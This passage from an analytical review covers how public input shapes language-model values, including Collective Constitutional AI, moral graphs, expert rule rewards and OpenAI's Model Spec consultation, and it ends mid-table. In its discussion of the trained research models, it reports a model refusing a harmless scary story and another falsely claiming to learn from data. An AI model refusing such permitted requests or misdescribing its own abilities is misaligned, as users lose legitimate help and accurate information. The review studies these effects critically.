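With languages, by contrast, a developer may not want training in one to carry over to the others. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, used English-language party manifestos from seven countries to train left-wing and right-wing LoRA adapters by DPO. Each training set had 20,000 examples in which a model agreed or disagreed with a political statement. The researchers tested the adapters on Phi-3.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.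 They used many wordings of 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party.

The models' positions moved in all five languages, although the training was only in English. In the main experiment, the languages differed significantly in just one case, the right-wing Llama adapter's position on expanding the welfare state. The right-wing adapters moved the models further than the left-wing ones because the original models already leaned left.

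The test closely resembled the training, since the models had to agree or disagree in both. When the researchers asked for short opinionated texts, the adapters still moved the models in the expected direction, but almost all models continued to lean left, including those with right-wing adapters. The share of usable answers in the agreement test also fell, for example from 98.1% to 86.5% in French. Part of that drop may come from comparing different sets of models. Weeber and colleagues also suggest that training in English may have led the models to answer in English when prompted in another language.

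This transfer is convenient for a bilingual community, which can train an adapter in one language and use it in both. But an adapter that represents a country's English speakers would also change the model's answers to the country's French speakers. It would be safer to attach each adapter only for users in the group it represents than to rely on the language of the question to distinguish the groups. The study covered only widely used Western languages, so it offers little guidance for a community whose language was rare in the model's original training data.

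### What an adapter adds to a prompt

A community's stance might also be little more than remembered reactions to familiar events. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, tested this with Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram and conservative and liberal Americans on X. They fine-tuned models on posts from before an event, then suppressed the models' knowledge of the event by switching off the internal components most associated with it. One event was the massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, which became known in April 2022. Suppression reduced the models' accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about Bucha from 92.3% to 1.3%. When asked what had happened there, one model described a town in Austria.

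The researchers then gave the models brief, anonymised descriptions of the event and sorted the responses by the kind of reasoning they used, such as calling the event staged or pointing to physical evidence. They compared the mix of responses with the mix in the community's real posts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The table summarises the results for six combinations of community and event.

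| How the model was set up | Average divergence | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the community's earlier posts | 0.11 | 0.09–0.13 |
| Told in a system prompt to take the community's perspective | 0.13 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Set up for the opposing community | 0.30 | 0.21–0.34 |
| No community given | 0.44 | 0.35–0.51 |

The fine-tuned models stayed close to their communities even with information about the event removed, so they were not just repeating memorized facts. But a single sentence telling the model that it was a pro-Russian military blogger worked nearly as well as training on thousands of posts. The original model could evidently already imitate how such bloggers tend to respond to accusations, and removing information about one event did not remove that ability. The large divergence for opposing communities may also be partly due to the categories, because Gerard and colleagues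 drew up a separate list for each community, and responses in one side's style will often not fit the other side's list.

Prompts don't work as well for lesser-known communities. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) built 12,149 test items from 6,919 Reddit communities and tested 17 models on them without fine-tuning, including a profile of the community in each prompt. The most accurate model picked the comment a community would like best, usually from four options, 40.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The best model at predicting how the community's support was spread over the comments reached a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.17.

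The models seemed much better at recognising communities. Given a question, some responses and the pattern of votes on them, GPT-4o picked the right community 84.3% of the time. However, it kept 92% of that accuracy when the researchers hid the votes, so it was mostly recognising the subject and the wording, which is much easier than predicting which responses a community would support.

Accuracy was also lower for communities with fewer members, and a citizens' assembly is smaller and less documented than almost any of them. Lin and Wei found that replacing the summary in the prompt with raw conversations from the community helped. That is a reason to keep an assembly's transcripts as well as its final report, whether developers use them for prompting or training.

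They also fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on preferences from many communities and tested it on SocioBench, a benchmark for predicting how individuals answered sociological surveys. The fine-tuned model predicted answers more accurately than the original model did when given a description of the person in its prompt. This supports the idea that learning about communities helps a model predict individuals, but it does not show that training a model for one community makes it better at representing that community.

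### Groups that did not deliberate

None of the people in these studies took part in an organised deliberation, such as a citizens' assembly or deliberative poll. The Pew and General Social Survey respondents answered individually, and the manifestos set out party positions. Bloggers and Reddit users respond to one another, but without a balanced briefing, a facilitator or a joint decision to make. Lin and Wei had to estimate Reddit preferences from votes, and users can upvote a comment for its humour as easily as for its argument.

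The Bucha experiment shows what can go wrong when a developer treats such opinions as a group's considered view. About two thirds of Russian-aligned bloggers' posts on the massacre called it staged. The model fine-tuned on their earlier posts likewise generated text calling the reports "a carefully orchestrated information provocation". A model scores better the more closely its output matches the pattern in the bloggers' posts.

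An adapter might also fail to learn the changes that deliberation makes. DPO clearly separated Democrats from Republicans, who disagree about a great deal, but it barely separated people by marital status. Opinions before and after a deliberation will probably also be hard to separate, since discussion detectably shifted answers to only 4 of 36 survey items in the American part of Meta's 2023 forum.

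Suppose the most common answer had changed only on those four items. Zhao and colleagues' method would discard the other 32, because they could not teach an adapter how the two sets of opinions differ. At 30 pairs per question, that would leave 120 training pairs, compared with 28,170 for each political party. Training on the full spread of answers, as Suh and colleagues did, would preserve smaller changes, but the adapter could reproduce them only if its errors on new questions were smaller than the changes themselves.

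## Collective Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI uses a model to turn written rules into training data, so a group too small to write thousands of training examples can write rules instead. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They then trained a model on the resulting rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues say they believe it was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

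The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes the experiment as part of the organisation's Alignment Assemblies programme, which Taiwan's digital ministry had also joined. Unlike the Taiwanese developers, the researchers published the rules, the votes and a comparison with a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, so readers can follow the public's input most of the way from proposal to finished model.

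### From 1,127 statements to 275

A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the adult population of the United States by age, gender, income and region. Race was not a criterion because the company's tools did not cover it. Recruits also needed to have talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this screen had produced many confused or meaningless submissions.

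Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of a product requires much less interest than both reading about the technology and discussing it. The participants probably resemble Americans who were already following AI more than they resemble the whole adult population.

The participants used a modified version of Polis, where they could agree, disagree or pass on each statement. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements as examples of suitable rules, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person by the researchers' count.

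CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand, and 275 remained. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's October 2023 post, lists the criteria. Statements could be removed for being hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly worded, technically infeasible, or about product features rather than values. What counts as infeasible changes with technology. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything. A model that can send emails could make such reports, so the statement would now present a real choice about behaviour.

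At 34 votes each, a typical participant voted on no more than about an eighth of the 275 statements.

### Group-aware consensus

The researchers chose among the remaining statements using group-aware consensus, an idea CIP later built into Community Models. The software places each participant on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike are close together, then divides the map into clusters. It found two groups, of 708 and 386 people, apparently counted before the researchers removed invalid participants.

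A statement's score is the product of its support in each group:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Here *P(agree | g, s)* is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* agrees with statement *s*. The score is 1 if everyone in every group agrees, and 0 if any group has no members who agree.

Suppose group A has 80% of the voters and group B has 20%, and they vote on two invented statements.

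| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | Support overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should never refuse a request" | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| "The AI should keep its answers short" | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The statement about refusals ranks first by a simple count of votes, 76% to 60%, but the statement about short answers ranks first by the product. Its score is twice as high because group B's opposition lowers the score of the statement about refusals. The formula does not include group size, so a group with a fifth of the voters counts as much as one with four fifths.

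Neither statement would have entered the public constitution, because every statement chosen for it scored at least 0.723. To reach that score, a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each, and one with 95% in one group needed 76% in the other. Many statements scored that high. The median score was 0.70, and scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96.

Small differences near the cut-off mean little, though. Even if all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have received about 139 on average, with roughly 49 from the smaller group. With 49 voters and 85% support, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so chance must have decided some of the close cases. The same cut-off would also not suit a consultation with more groups, because each additional group lowers the product. A statement with 85% support in each of three groups would score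 only 0.61.

### What the rewriting decided

The researchers set the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not according to how much agreement a rule should need. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that document and took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 ideas from the public. They chose this length because they knew training worked with it and wanted to reduce the risk of failure. If Anthropic's document had been longer, the public's constitution would have included less popular statements.

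Three people then merged similar statements. For example, ten statements about bias and objectivity became four clauses, and three about disability became one. Because the judging model draws one clause at random for each comparison, a topic's influence depends on how many clauses mention it. After merging, "Choose the response that is least scary" was as likely to be drawn as the clause on freedom, equality and fair treatment.

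The researchers merged duplicate statements because people may have repeated an idea only because they had not seen someone else's version. Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and is not sure it made the right choice. The company's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless".

Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two answers. One participant had written "Never sexually harass", which the moderators changed to "The AI should never sexually harass users". The corresponding clause favours the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This rewording turned an absolute ban into a comparison and changed the test from what the AI does to how users see it. The training method required a comparison, because the judging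 model has to pick one answer even if both are bad, but the researchers chose to refer to users' perceptions.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the public's 75 clauses next to the company's 58 principles. The researchers estimate that about half of the concepts overlap. The public's clauses put more emphasis on objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and they more often describe good behaviour than prohibit bad behaviour.

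The company's list covers several subjects that the public's does not. Three principles discourage the model from giving the impression of medical, legal or financial expertise, and four concern offence to people from non-Western or poorer societies. One of the seed statements was about respect for non-Western perspectives, but none of the 75 clauses directly corresponds to it. This gap matters for a product used worldwide. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that other publics might write different principles.

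At least nine of the 75 clauses repeat or absorb a seed statement, including the clauses on torture, threatening behaviour and human rights. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have changed the outcome, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. They may be right, since participants voted for these statements and might have proposed similar ones anyway, but in those cases the public was approving text that the researchers had written.

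The judging model gets little guidance from clauses that require it to choose the answer that has "the most good qualities" or is "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who must fall back on values such as justice or policy when the rules and earlier cases leave several answers open. The judging model has to do this almost every time it applies a clause as open as "most acceptable", and the values it falls back on come from its earlier training.

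### Two models with different constitutions

The researchers trained a Public model on the public's constitution and a Standard model on the company's. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a smaller Anthropic model, and were trained with the same original training data, human ratings of helpfulness, prompts, settings and random seeds. Any systematic difference between them should therefore come from the constitutions. But with only one model per constitution, a small difference might not recur in a second run.

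Training was harder than Anthropic expected. Early versions answered "hey" with an apology for their previous inappropriate and harmful responses, because the harmlessness data outweighed the helpfulness data. The researchers reduced the weight of the harmlessness data after people evaluated the models. They doubt they could have trained the models without working closely with the developers of Constitutional AI, which is discouraging for a community that wants to train a model this way by itself.

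The table compares the two models with the commercial Claude Instant 1.2, whose extra product features make it only a rough reference point.

| Test | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

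The Elo scores come from people who talked to two models at once and picked the better response at each turn, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Higher scores are better, although the paper's table labels the last row "Harmfulness". The Standard model's 22-point lead means raters would prefer it about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely statistically significant, while the company reported no significant difference in an earlier post.

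The public's constitution therefore did little or no damage to the model's abilities, and people noticed little difference in conversation. If the gap in harmlessness is real, the merging may have contributed to it, because the company's constitution kept its many similar principles about harm. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### Lower bias and the public's views

The clearest difference was on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it has too little information to answer a question. A question might describe a wheelchair user and a colleague at a meeting, give no evidence about how well either works, and ask which of them was bad at the job. The right answer is that it is impossible to tell. The Public model had lower bias scores than the Standard model on all nine social dimensions, and lower scores than Claude Instant on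 six. Anthropic describes the difference between the Public and Standard models as clear but small.

A low bias score on BBQ doesn't show that the model adopted the public's views. The benchmark's creators decided which answers were right, without input from the 1,002 participants. If many Americans hold a stereotype, a model that copied their opinions would show more bias on BBQ. A low score is desirable for other reasons, but a developer could also achieve it with rules the public had never seen.

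It is also uncertain whether particular clauses led to particular improvements. The researchers suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain the especially large improvement on disability. But the improvement on physical appearance was also among the largest, and no clause mentions appearance. General caution could explain both, since a model that declines to pick a person more often also gets a lower bias score.

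The test of political leaning provides some evidence of such caution. The researchers gave the models survey questions from OpinionQA and measured how closely their answers resembled those of Americans with different ideologies. Both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives, and the choice of constitution did not measurably change that balance. But the Public model's similarity scores were 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion.

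On the one test that compared the models' answers with the public's, the model trained on the public's rules gave answers further from the public's. This doesn't mean the training failed, because the participants had asked for an unbiased chatbot that sticks to facts, and such a chatbot should hold back on political questions that its users would answer. Neither the bias test nor the opinion test can therefore establish whether the model follows the constitution, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of this.

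The researchers instead offer example answers, mostly to prompts that two of them wrote to bring out differences between the constitutions. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it was real, while the Standard model said that it had no view on controversial claims. The Public model also refused to tell a scary story about death, and the Standard model told one. The researchers connect this refusal to the clause about being "least scary". Their explanation is plausible, and it illustrates how a rule adopted without discussion can have unintended effects, since someone who voted for it may have been thinking of threatening chatbots rather than ghost stories.

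In another example, the researchers asked the models whether they could learn new things. The Public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter with more data, while the Standard model correctly said that it did not learn from experience. The researchers trace the Public model's answer to a clause favouring responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". The same constitution has several clauses about truthfulness but no rule for which clause should prevail, and the researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts.

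The training prompts add to the uncertainty. The researchers used the same prompts for both constitutions, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake" because some of the public's clauses may not be relevant to any of them. If no prompt involves a person with a disability, for instance, the judging model can draw the clause on disability hundreds of times and still have little basis for choosing the more accessible answer. The clause would then have little effect, however many people had voted for it.

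### What entered released Claude models

In their instructions, participants read that the rules would be used "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and that by voting they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI laboratory. However, the model that the researchers trained on the rules was a research model.

Anthropic announced its Claude 3 models in March 2024. The company's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that, as a result of the public input process, it added a principle to the models' constitution about understanding and accessibility for people with disabilities, and that this principle lowered the models' stereotype bias. Most of the other principles remained as the company had published them in May 2023.

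The public's constitution therefore contributed one principle out of 75 to a released family of models, and Anthropic chose which one without letting participants vote. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, recommend judging such projects by Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which runs from participation staged for show, through consultation, to real control. By that standard the project was a consultation, because Anthropic had no obligation to act on the result.

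In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that gives both rules and the reasons for them. The company sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and it expects to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields in future. Its announcement does not mention a public vote. The new format would also make the 2023 procedure harder to repeat, since people can vote on a one-line rule much more easily than on pages of connected argument.

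### Voting without discussion

Anthropic called the procedure an "online deliberation process". One advantage it has over a deliberative poll is that participants could add their own proposals to the agenda, which partly answers Revel and Pénigaud's objection to choosing among options set by others.

The participants never discussed the statements they voted on. They couldn't ask what a statement meant, give a reason for rejecting it, or suggest a better wording after seeing how others had voted. They had a short page of instructions and answers to some common questions, but no balanced briefing or access to experts. Participants had to have read and talked about AI, so they had some familiarity with the subject, but their information could have come from anywhere. The researchers did not survey opinions before and after, so there is no way to tell whether taking part changed anyone's mind.

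The constitution is therefore a collection of popular first responses rather than a deliberated view. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion could produce "a more reflective public voice". They would also have liked to show participants examples of model behaviour, so that people could see how an abstract principle works in practice. The scary story refusal would have been a useful example, because participants who saw it might have limited the rule to unprompted threats or dropped it.

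The lack of discussion also makes the apparent consensus harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues measured division as 1 minus the gap between the share who agree and the share who disagree. The median was 0.25, a gap of 75 percentage points, which they take as a sign that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". However, many of the statements were very general, and the researchers recognise that people who agree on a principle may still disagree about how to apply it.

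### Majority rule and recorded disagreement

Choosing rules by popularity can be criticised as majority rule. The product formula partly addresses this, since the smaller of the two opinion groups could block a statement that the larger one liked, but it protects only people who vote alike across many statements. Suppose wheelchair users make up a tenth of each opinion group and all reject a statement that everyone else supports. The product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, well above the cut-off. The researchers did not break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so they could not check whether this had happened.

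A minority can also only block statements, not get them included. One excluded statement would have had the AI put the common good above individual preferences, and another would have had it put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as potentially controversial seed statements, and the opinion groups disagreed about them. With both left out, the constitution gives no guidance on the conflict between them and no indication that participants were divided. Seed statements on free speech, marginalised communities and support for democracy have no direct counterpart in the final text either.

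Beltoft and colleagues object that a constitution which settles every disagreement in a single text represents only some of the people it covers and has "called the selection consensus". Their proposal, written mainly for national AI models and with Denmark as its example, is to give every provision one of three labels:

- A provision is *settled* if deliberation leads to text that nobody materially objects to. Most provisions should be in this category.
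- It is *contested* if a disagreement in good faith remains. The constitution then contains a primary version and one or more minority versions with equal standing, along with a record of who proposed each version and why.
- It is *underdetermined* if the drafters deliberately leave the matter open until they know where and how people will use the model, for example because two countries' laws conflict.

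Beltoft and colleagues set three conditions for the contested label to keep it from being used to avoid hard decisions. The disagreement must survive informed deliberation, belong to a constituency rather than scattered individuals, and concern values rather than facts. The same body should draft all the versions, since a minority text written by someone else could easily be worse. Regular reviews would allow a minority version to become the primary one and would show whether the same constituency kept losing, which readers can't see in a document that records only the winning positions.

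This is a good answer to the problem of the missing conflicts, but it could not simply be applied to the votes from 2023, because the labels require deliberation and the project included none. The dispute between liberty and the common good clearly concerns values, but no one knows whether it would have survived deliberation. The two opinion groups are also clusters of similar votes rather than constituencies with a known place in society.

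Beltoft and colleagues tested their process's resistance to sabotage in a simulation. The constitution remained stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that well-intentioned members held three quarters of the seats on the deliberating body. The result provides no evidence about whether real participants would accept the labels or whether a model could learn from them.

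The model's developers decide how it behaves on contested provisions. They might have it present all the versions, use the primary one by default, or refer the question to a person, but they would have to train that behaviour deliberately. If they only added both versions of the liberty provision to the list of principles, training would reward opposite answers to the same prompt, depending on which principle was drawn at random, and the model might learn a compromise that neither side had proposed.

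## Turning public reasons into rules for models

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI proposed rules and voted on them, but the researchers didn't ask for their reasons. When someone supported "The AI should be fun", the researchers could only guess what that person wanted from a chatbot. Four other projects, published between 2024 and 2026, collected accounts of how people make difficult choices, the goals people have for an AI, and their reasons for preferring one answer to another. In all four, language models or experts did much of the work of turning this material into rules.

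### Interviews about values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that the statements people approve on Polis mix policies, goals and vague hopes. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that a person uses in making a choice and cares about for its own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check both that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

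The researchers tested their method, moral graph elicitation, on 500 Americans who matched the population by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the work, and the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* presents it as the first run of a process called Democratic Fine-Tuning. Each participant picked one of three messages to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. In another, a parent asked how to handle a 10-year-old who refused to do his homework. In the third, a user asked what weapons the January 6th rioters had used.

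A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participants about what an assistant should consider when it replies. If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot could ask what good the rule protects, when the person had lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so. It used the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things the person pays attention to. Participants could edit their cards, and 97% ended up with one.

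The cards distinguish ideas that a single word would merge. The researchers give three cards that could all go under "honesty". One is about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, one is about noticing how words could be misunderstood, and one is about speaking in line with one's authentic self even when that is hard. An assistant would reply differently depending on which card it followed.

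### Which value is wiser

Next, each participant read three short stories by GPT-4. In each story, a fictional person switched from acting on one value to acting on another, and the participant said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second and labelled it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

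To find the best value for a context, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm Google developed for ranking web pages. Imagine someone wandering around the graph. At each step they usually follow an arrow to a wiser value, but sometimes they jump to a value at random, and they always jump if no arrow leads onward. A value's PageRank is the share of time they spend there:

$$PR(v) = b + 0.85\sum_{u \to v}\frac{PR(u)}{L(u)}$$

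Here *b* is the equal share that every value gets from random jumps, *L(u)* is the number of arrows leaving value *u*, and 0.85 is the usual probability of following an arrow. The sum covers every value with an arrow to *v*.

In a made-up graph about advising someone in distress, arrows run from "list several viewpoints" and "offer reassurance" to "help them put their own view into words". A single arrow runs from there to "help them imagine living with each choice".

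| Value | Arrows arriving | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| List several viewpoints | 0 | 0.125 |
| Offer reassurance | 0 | 0.125 |
| Help them put their own view into words | 2 | 0.338 |
| Help them imagine living with each choice | 1 | 0.412 |

Counting arrows would select the third value, but PageRank selects the fourth because the third value's support passes to it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone to name the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals.

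This can help people with relevant experience. Sixty participants told the chatbot that they had had or considered an abortion, and the value they described most often was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is promising but concerns only one value in one scenario.

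The same feature makes the outcome fragile. In the invented graph, deleting the last arrow would change the winner. Three stories for each of 500 people make 1,500 judgments, so each of the 100 arrows is based on an average of at most 15. The researchers had GPT-4 write the stories so that each change of values looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could check by giving some participants the same pair of values in the opposite order.

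About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value had a fair position in the graph. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran two Polis consultations on comparable samples, and the moral graph scored higher on every question they considered relevant to legitimacy.

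When participants chose values to apply to their scenario, they picked cards written for other scenarios about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that the cards carry over to new situations. But the cards could also have been too general to belong to any particular situation, which would weaken the claim that they give a model specific guidance.

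The interviews let people think about their position, and the stories presented an argument for a different one. But the participants never spoke to one another, and a language model supplied the arguments. The graph therefore reflects more thought than a vote does, but it does not represent the position of a group that has discussed the question.

In a demonstration, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to look up a suitable card at each turn of a conversation. They also propose training a model on preference pairs in which the better answer follows the wiser value. In 2024 they wrote that they were fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph, but their paper has no results from that training. The ratings above therefore apply to the elicitation process and the graph, and do not show whether training on a moral graph would change a model's behaviour.

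### Public goals and expert rules

People who agree on a goal can still disagree about how to reach it. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who is comparing two answers a chatbot could give to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, but she has no medical training and may choose the more dangerous answer. If she does, a model trained on her choice would learn her mistake.

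The researchers therefore asked the public only about objectives and left the rules to experts. They covered three kinds of mental health question: requests for information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 Americans took part in an online dialogue, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements that had support across different parts of the population. Seven mental health experts refined the drafts in a two-hour workshop, and about 300 people then voted on the revised objectives. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the least supportive segment of the public.

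The final sets of objectives had between 96% and 98% support. Support was at least 92% in every segment, whether by age, religion, party or another characteristic. An earlier project by some of the same researchers had asked the public to approve a whole policy for how models should handle mental health, and 76% did.

The experts then helped to write between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of question and judged whether each rule would help or hinder each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to do harm, averaged over the objectives. GPT-4o graded how well an answer followed each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The answer's overall score, called a rule-based reward, is the weighted average

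$$R = \frac{\sum_r w_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where *w_r* is the weight of rule *r* and *s_r* is the grade. The weights in the study ranged from 0.13 to 0.65. An answer that follows a rule with the highest weight and breaks one with the lowest would score (0.65 − 0.13) / (0.65 + 0.13), or 0.67. The formula lets good behaviour under one rule make up for a violation of another, which could be dangerous if the broken rule was essential in that situation. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores interactions between rules.

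To test the reward, mental health experts rated how well 65 answers served the objectives. The reward's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.841. Its AUC was 0.964, which means it scored an answer the experts considered aligned above one they considered misaligned in about 96% of such pairs. These are strong results for a simple formula, although 65 answers is a small test.

The results show that the reward can substitute for expert judgment, but not that the public would approve of the answers that score well, since the public voted on objectives and never saw the rules applied. Nearly everyone can support both protecting a user's life and respecting their privacy, yet a chatbot talking to someone at risk may have to choose between them. The researchers used the public's preferences to rank the objectives, but the formula gives each objective equal weight, so the reward leaves out the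 hardest part of the public's decision, which was how to prioritise them.

Konya and colleagues suggest using the reward to produce data for fine-tuning, or to block a model's worst answers while it is in use. They did not train a model on the reward in this study.

### Principles from written reasons

A preference between two answers can have many explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase the message in English. The rater preferred the other, longer reply, which asks what the two invented words mean. The rater wrote that the longer reply was considerate and the shorter one a little snarky. Without those written reasons, an observer might conclude that the rater likes detailed answers.

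Inverse Constitutional AI works out principles from preferences alone by having a language model guess what could explain them. Bell and colleagues' alternative, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses people's own words from two existing datasets, one of raters' reasons for preferring particular answers and one of survey responses about what principles an AI should follow in general. The survey responses matter because raters seldom mention subjects that ordinary answers don't raise. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the raters' comments and 11.5% of the survey responses.

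A language model rewrote each comment as one or more principles. Software grouped similar principles, and the language model summarised the most central ones in each group. The researchers then scored the principles that came from raters by how well they predicted the raters' choices:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{relevant comparisons} + 9}$$

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is relevant to 10 comparisons and right about all of them scores 10/19, or 0.53, while one that is relevant to 200 and right about 140 scores 140/209, or 0.67. This is sensible for rules about tone, but it would tend to exclude a rule for rare emergencies. The researchers ranked the survey principles by how similar the statements in each group were, as a rough substitute for consensus, instead of using this score. They then combined the top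 five principles from each source into a constitution of ten.

They showed 51 people this constitution alongside one produced by the inverse method, and 80% preferred the grounded one for their own use. The same share chose it to govern AI for the whole United States. Leaving out ties, 96% rated the grounded constitution higher for moral grounding, 74% for coherence and 71% for how acceptable it would be to a diverse community.

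When another 50 people rated principles from both constitutions one at a time, the advantage disappeared. The only difference the researchers count as significant was in fairness, where the inverse method's principles scored higher (4.33 out of 5, against 4.08). Bell and colleagues conclude that the quality of a constitution depends on more than the quality of its individual principles. People who see a whole list can notice what is missing from it, and one participant said that the inverse constitution focused more on style and did not cover ethical reporting.

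However, the comparison doesn't establish how much the written reasons contributed. The grounded constitution also drew on survey responses, and every comment that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured it. The survey responses might account for most of its lead. A constitution built from raters' reasons alone would have been a better comparison.

Bell and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on each constitution. They used Bai and colleagues' method of criticism and revision, but with DPO in place of reinforcement learning. They then read the resulting models' answers to 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour and labelled what each answer did.

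| Measure | Grounded constitution | Inverse constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language understanding (MMLU) | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| Accuracy on the stereotype test (BBQ) | 42.3% | 42.7% |
| Answers that reduced harm or redirected the user | 75% | 37% |
| Answers with harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |

The constitutions made no meaningful difference on the standard tests, but the models behaved very differently when users asked for something harmful. This is good evidence that the wording of ten principles can affect a small model's behaviour. The researchers labelled the responses themselves, so independent readers might get somewhat different percentages.

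The principles came from comments by people who had never met and who had written them for other purposes. These people did not see the constitution that the software made from their words. Bell and colleagues call it a candidate constitution and say the people concerned should discuss and ratify it before a developer trains a model on it.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI had already published rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec, and wanted to know whether the public agreed with them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared these rules with the judgments of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

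OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers without reading the Spec and explained their rankings. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

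The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI points out that this model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted vague rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's earlier training rather than the Spec.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into amendments. In the automated one, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the material and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The automated method missed that participants would want an assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed it. However, a person couldn't read everything with many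 more participants.

Proposals then went through the company's internal review, which adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. Two summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give the same three examples:

| Subject | What happened |
|---|---|
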